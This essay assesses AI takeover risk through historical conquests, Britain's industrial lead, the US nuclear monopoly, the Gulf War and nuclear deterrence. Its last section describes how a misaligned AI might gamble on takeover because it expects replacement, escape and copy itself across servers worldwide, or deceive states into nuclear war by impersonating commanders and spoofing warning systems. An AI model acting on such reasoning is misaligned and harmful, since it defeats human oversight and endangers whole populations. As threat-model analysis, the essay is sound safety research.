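In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020), Kokotajlo discusses how Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztecs, Francisco Pizarro conquered the Incas, and Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand men, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo argues that the conquerors' technology was better than their opponents' but not overwhelmingly so, and that some of Albuquerque's enemies had more cannons than he did. He thinks the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they or their countrymen had done this sort of thing before. He concludes that in a world full of lesser AIs, an AI that was only somewhat better might still take over.

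By the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allied local warriors. Many of these allies resented Aztec rule, and the Spanish later broke their treaties with them. The case therefore counts against premise 6 of the crowded-world argument, that rivals would choose to resist. It is much weaker evidence on whether a leader could defeat everyone else together, because Cortés never had to.

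In the comments on the essay, Barnett objected that the conquests were mostly due to disease. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which led to a civil war, and within a few years smallpox had killed between 60% and 90% of the population. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Albuquerque's victories, and that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had taken their emperor hostage and found allies.

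They also disagreed about how much an epidemic weakens a state. Suppose a small force conquers an empire 10,000 times its size. If disease has killed 90% of the empire's people and reduced its strength in proportion, the force has still overcome a 1,000-to-one disadvantage. Barnett thought a state with so many deaths might barely function, because its chain of command would collapse. If the empire's strength fell by 99.9%, the disadvantage would be only ten to one. Kokotajlo at first added the caveat that such conquests might require "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three history books.

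Albuquerque is the best evidence for Kokotajlo's view, since disease can't explain his success. But he wanted ports rather than whole empires, and he failed to take Aden, so ships could still carry goods up the Red Sea to Egypt. Kokotajlo also acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with AI, which is that no AI will have practised taking over the world. Intelligence would have to make up for the missing experience.

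### Britain's industrial lead

Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. A similar mill was running in Germany about 12 years later, and Samuel Slater, who had memorised the designs, had started one in the United States by the end of 1790. Other countries took several decades longer to build comparable industries.

Britain had an enormous advantage over countries without modern industry. In the First Opium War of 1839–1842, about 20,000 soldiers and sailors from Britain and India forced China, with roughly 400 million people, to open five ports and give up Hong Kong. But Britain never gained similar control over France, Germany or the United States. It needed allies to defeat Napoleon, and by 1913 both Germany and the United States manufactured more than it did.

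This supports the crowded-world argument only for the near-peers themselves, who did little to protect anyone further behind. France joined Britain in its second war against China, and the European powers later divided most of Africa among themselves. People could be in the same position among superintelligences that restrain one another but don't protect anyone weaker.

Britain's East India Company began conquering Indian states before Britain had gained most of its industrial lead. By the early nineteenth century, the company had an army of more than 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. The British government gradually brought the company under control and took over its territory in 1858. So a company that can conquer states abroad may still lose them to its own government.

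### Four years without a nuclear rival

The atomic bomb gave the United States an overwhelming advantage in a single capability, but this did not lead to domination. The United States tested its first bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949. In the four years between, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

One reason is that the United States had very few bombs. The Department of Energy lists 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, with an average yield of 20 to 25 kilotons, about the same as the Nagasaki bomb. Fewer may have been ready for use, since in early 1947 the stockpile probably consisted of parts for seven bombs, none fully assembled. The stockpile then doubled about every six and a half months, so the monopoly ended just as it was becoming useful.

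AI would have less of this problem, because a developer can run many copies of a model as soon as it has trained one. The leader would still face a delay if its plan required drones, robots or satellites.

Delivery was also difficult. The air force had modified only a few dozen B-29s to carry atomic bombs, and these bombers needed bases within range of Soviet targets. Even a successful attack might not have ended a war. The *Harmon Report* (1949), written for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, considered an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated up to 2.7 million deaths, but concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or critically weaken its leaders' control. That conclusion was plausible, since the country had just lost about 27 million people in the Second World War without surrendering. A technological leader with superhuman hacking ability could reach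 its targets without bombers, but disabling a country's computers might not make it surrender either.

The third explanation is that American leaders were unwilling to attack. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours that they did not think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. The National Security Council's 1948 draft *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare* even questioned whether to make any public decision on using the bomb while the United Nations was debating international control.

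How much this reassures us about AI depends on who holds the lead. A democracy might hold back for the same reasons. A small group that had seized power would need to worry less about public opinion, and a misaligned AI might care about it only as an obstacle.

The end of the American nuclear monopoly was easy to detect. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts how aircraft with special paper filters collected radioactive particles from the Soviet test, though some senior American officials still didn't believe the test had happened. A leader in AI will have no comparable instrument for detecting when a rival has matched its best system, nor will rivals have one for detecting when the leader has pulled ahead.

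### The Gulf War as a model

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the 1991 Gulf War as his main historical example in Situational Awareness, a 2024 series of essays. He says the American-led coalition had a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology and about as many troops as Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army. By his figures, the ground war took 100 hours and killed 292 coalition soldiers and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. The coalition lost 31 tanks, and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He infers that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

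The 100-hour ground war against Iraq came after the coalition had spent about five months moving its forces to the region and then more than five weeks bombing. The United States also had a much larger economy and many allies, so the length of its technological lead can't explain the whole result. Iraq had neither nuclear weapons nor a powerful ally willing to fight for it.

The Gulf War coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait and stopped, without trying to dominate Iraq. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. When the United States tried to decide who governed other countries, it sometimes failed despite an equally large lead, as in Vietnam and against the Taliban. The Gulf War is good evidence that a force with a 20-to-30-year technological lead can destroy an army in the open. An AI takeover would also require controlling the country afterwards, although an AI with millions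 of loyal robots might find that easier than the American army did.

### Why a first strike needs near certainty

Unlike Iraq or the Aztecs, a state that falls far behind in AI today could have nuclear weapons that would survive an attack, which would let it threaten to destroy the leader's cities in return. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue that this second-strike capability will probably continue to limit what even a very advanced state can do.

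To remove the threat, the leader would have to destroy the rival's weapons, disable the networks that command them, or intercept the missiles. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that any combination of these would be reliable enough. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be catastrophic. If a rival has ten submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and the leader has an independent 99% chance of destroying each, the leader has only a 33% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 99%, it would need a success rate of about 99.991% against each target.

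The leader also can't test the attack. If it tried out malware on a rival's nuclear command network, the rival might think a war had begun. Even if testing were possible, the leader would need about 33,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the attack would succeed at least 99.991% of the time. Simulations are only as good as the leader's knowledge of systems that the rival keeps secret.

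The objection is weaker for finding weapons than for destroying them, because a navy can follow submarines for months in peacetime and check whether it loses any. The United States was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines during parts of the Cold War, though never good enough for a disarming strike.

The defender can respond with cheap measures, such as decoys, netting over roads, and launchers that drive faster. The crowded-world argument doesn't need a rival with a secure arsenal to be a near-peer in AI. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output but little power to coerce it on matters it cares about. That is ten times the income ratio Sytsma used to mark an overwhelming lead.

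Some strategists would attack without being certain of success. American policy has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, so it may be worth destroying most of an enemy's weapons even if some survive. A leader who believed this and thought defeat was otherwise likely might attack with much lower odds of success.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani also accept that very fast AI progress could open dangerous windows before rivals adapt. Rivals would notice the leader filling the ocean with sensors, but might miss a large improvement in its analysis of satellite images it already had.

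### Whether AI could make disarming a rival affordable

In the June commentary *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026), a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that a successful first strike has been physically possible but too expensive. An attacker must prevent the rival from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any missiles that survive, and overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

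The leader could then afford to launch large numbers of radar satellites that detect submarine wakes, send underwater drones to follow the submarines, and put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that this could cut the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make a government more willing to order one.

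His main economic argument compares the cost of a missile with the cost of an interceptor. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side with the missiles can always build more than the other can afford to stop. An interceptor that costs only $100,000 would reverse the advantage, but that requires a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction he predicts would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and the rival could still add cheap decoys.

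Pimpale's evidence for the tenfold figure is also incomplete. He cites two rocket companies that spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and 21% or 22% on administration and sales. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper production and parts. He reasonably expects some savings there, because engineering and testing account for much of the price of many parts.

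A more serious problem is that Pimpale assumes the rival's costs stay the same. If China remained four to eight months behind in AI, it would probably have equally good engineering AI long before the United States could finish such projects. It could use that AI to build decoys, quieter submarines and more missiles. His scenario therefore requires a lead of years, or progress so fast that a few months are enough to build everything.

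The rival would also see much of it coming. Pimpale expects the rival to enlarge its arsenal, sabotage the leader's AI projects, or seek a treaty, though the leader would have little reason to sign one. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, describe more desperate measures. A state could let more officers order a launch, build a system that launches automatically unless someone regularly stops it, or threaten to set off a huge stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter. Missile defence would be useless against the last measure, but all three make an accidental catastrophe more likely.

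Aschenbrenner expects a lead of a couple of years to overcome all such defences, with tiny drones that find and sabotage nuclear weapons and factories that make thousands of interceptors for each missile. Goldstein and Salib are unsure. They note that nuclear weapons use old, simple technology and aren't connected to networks that an AI could hack, although the systems that transmit launch orders may be vulnerable.

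Even a secure arsenal protects only what its owner would risk nuclear war to defend. Goldstein and Salib expect a state far ahead in AI to win proxy wars and gain influence over countries without nuclear weapons. Nuclear retaliation also can't help a company whose competitor is seizing power in the country they share.

### Deterring a misaligned AI

A state needs near certainty before a first strike because it has so much to lose. Let G be the value it places on winning and C the cost of failure, both compared with doing nothing. It should attack only if its chance of success is greater than

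C ÷ (C + G).

If failure is 99 times as bad as victory is good, the state needs a 99% chance of victory. A misaligned AI might accept much worse odds, as Bostrom observed. It may not care about cities, and it has little to lose if it expects its developers to replace it soon anyway. If failure is only a ninth as bad for it as victory is good, a chance of just over 10% is enough.

Nuclear weapons can still threaten things such an AI needs, like chips, power stations and the people who run them. But this threat would deter the AI less once it no longer depended on human workers, or once it had spread copies of itself across many countries.

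The threat would also be hard to carry out. If a misaligned AI escaped from an American company and copied itself to servers around the world, China could not destroy it by bombing the United States, and would probably face nuclear retaliation. The AI might also have copies in China.

A misaligned AI might even exploit nuclear deterrence by tricking two states into attacking each other. The Modern War Institute's article warns that AI could convincingly imitate important people in a nuclear chain of command or feed false images into warning systems. Automatic launch systems would make it easier to trigger an attack this way, so a state that adopted one to deter a more advanced rival could become more vulnerable to its own AI.
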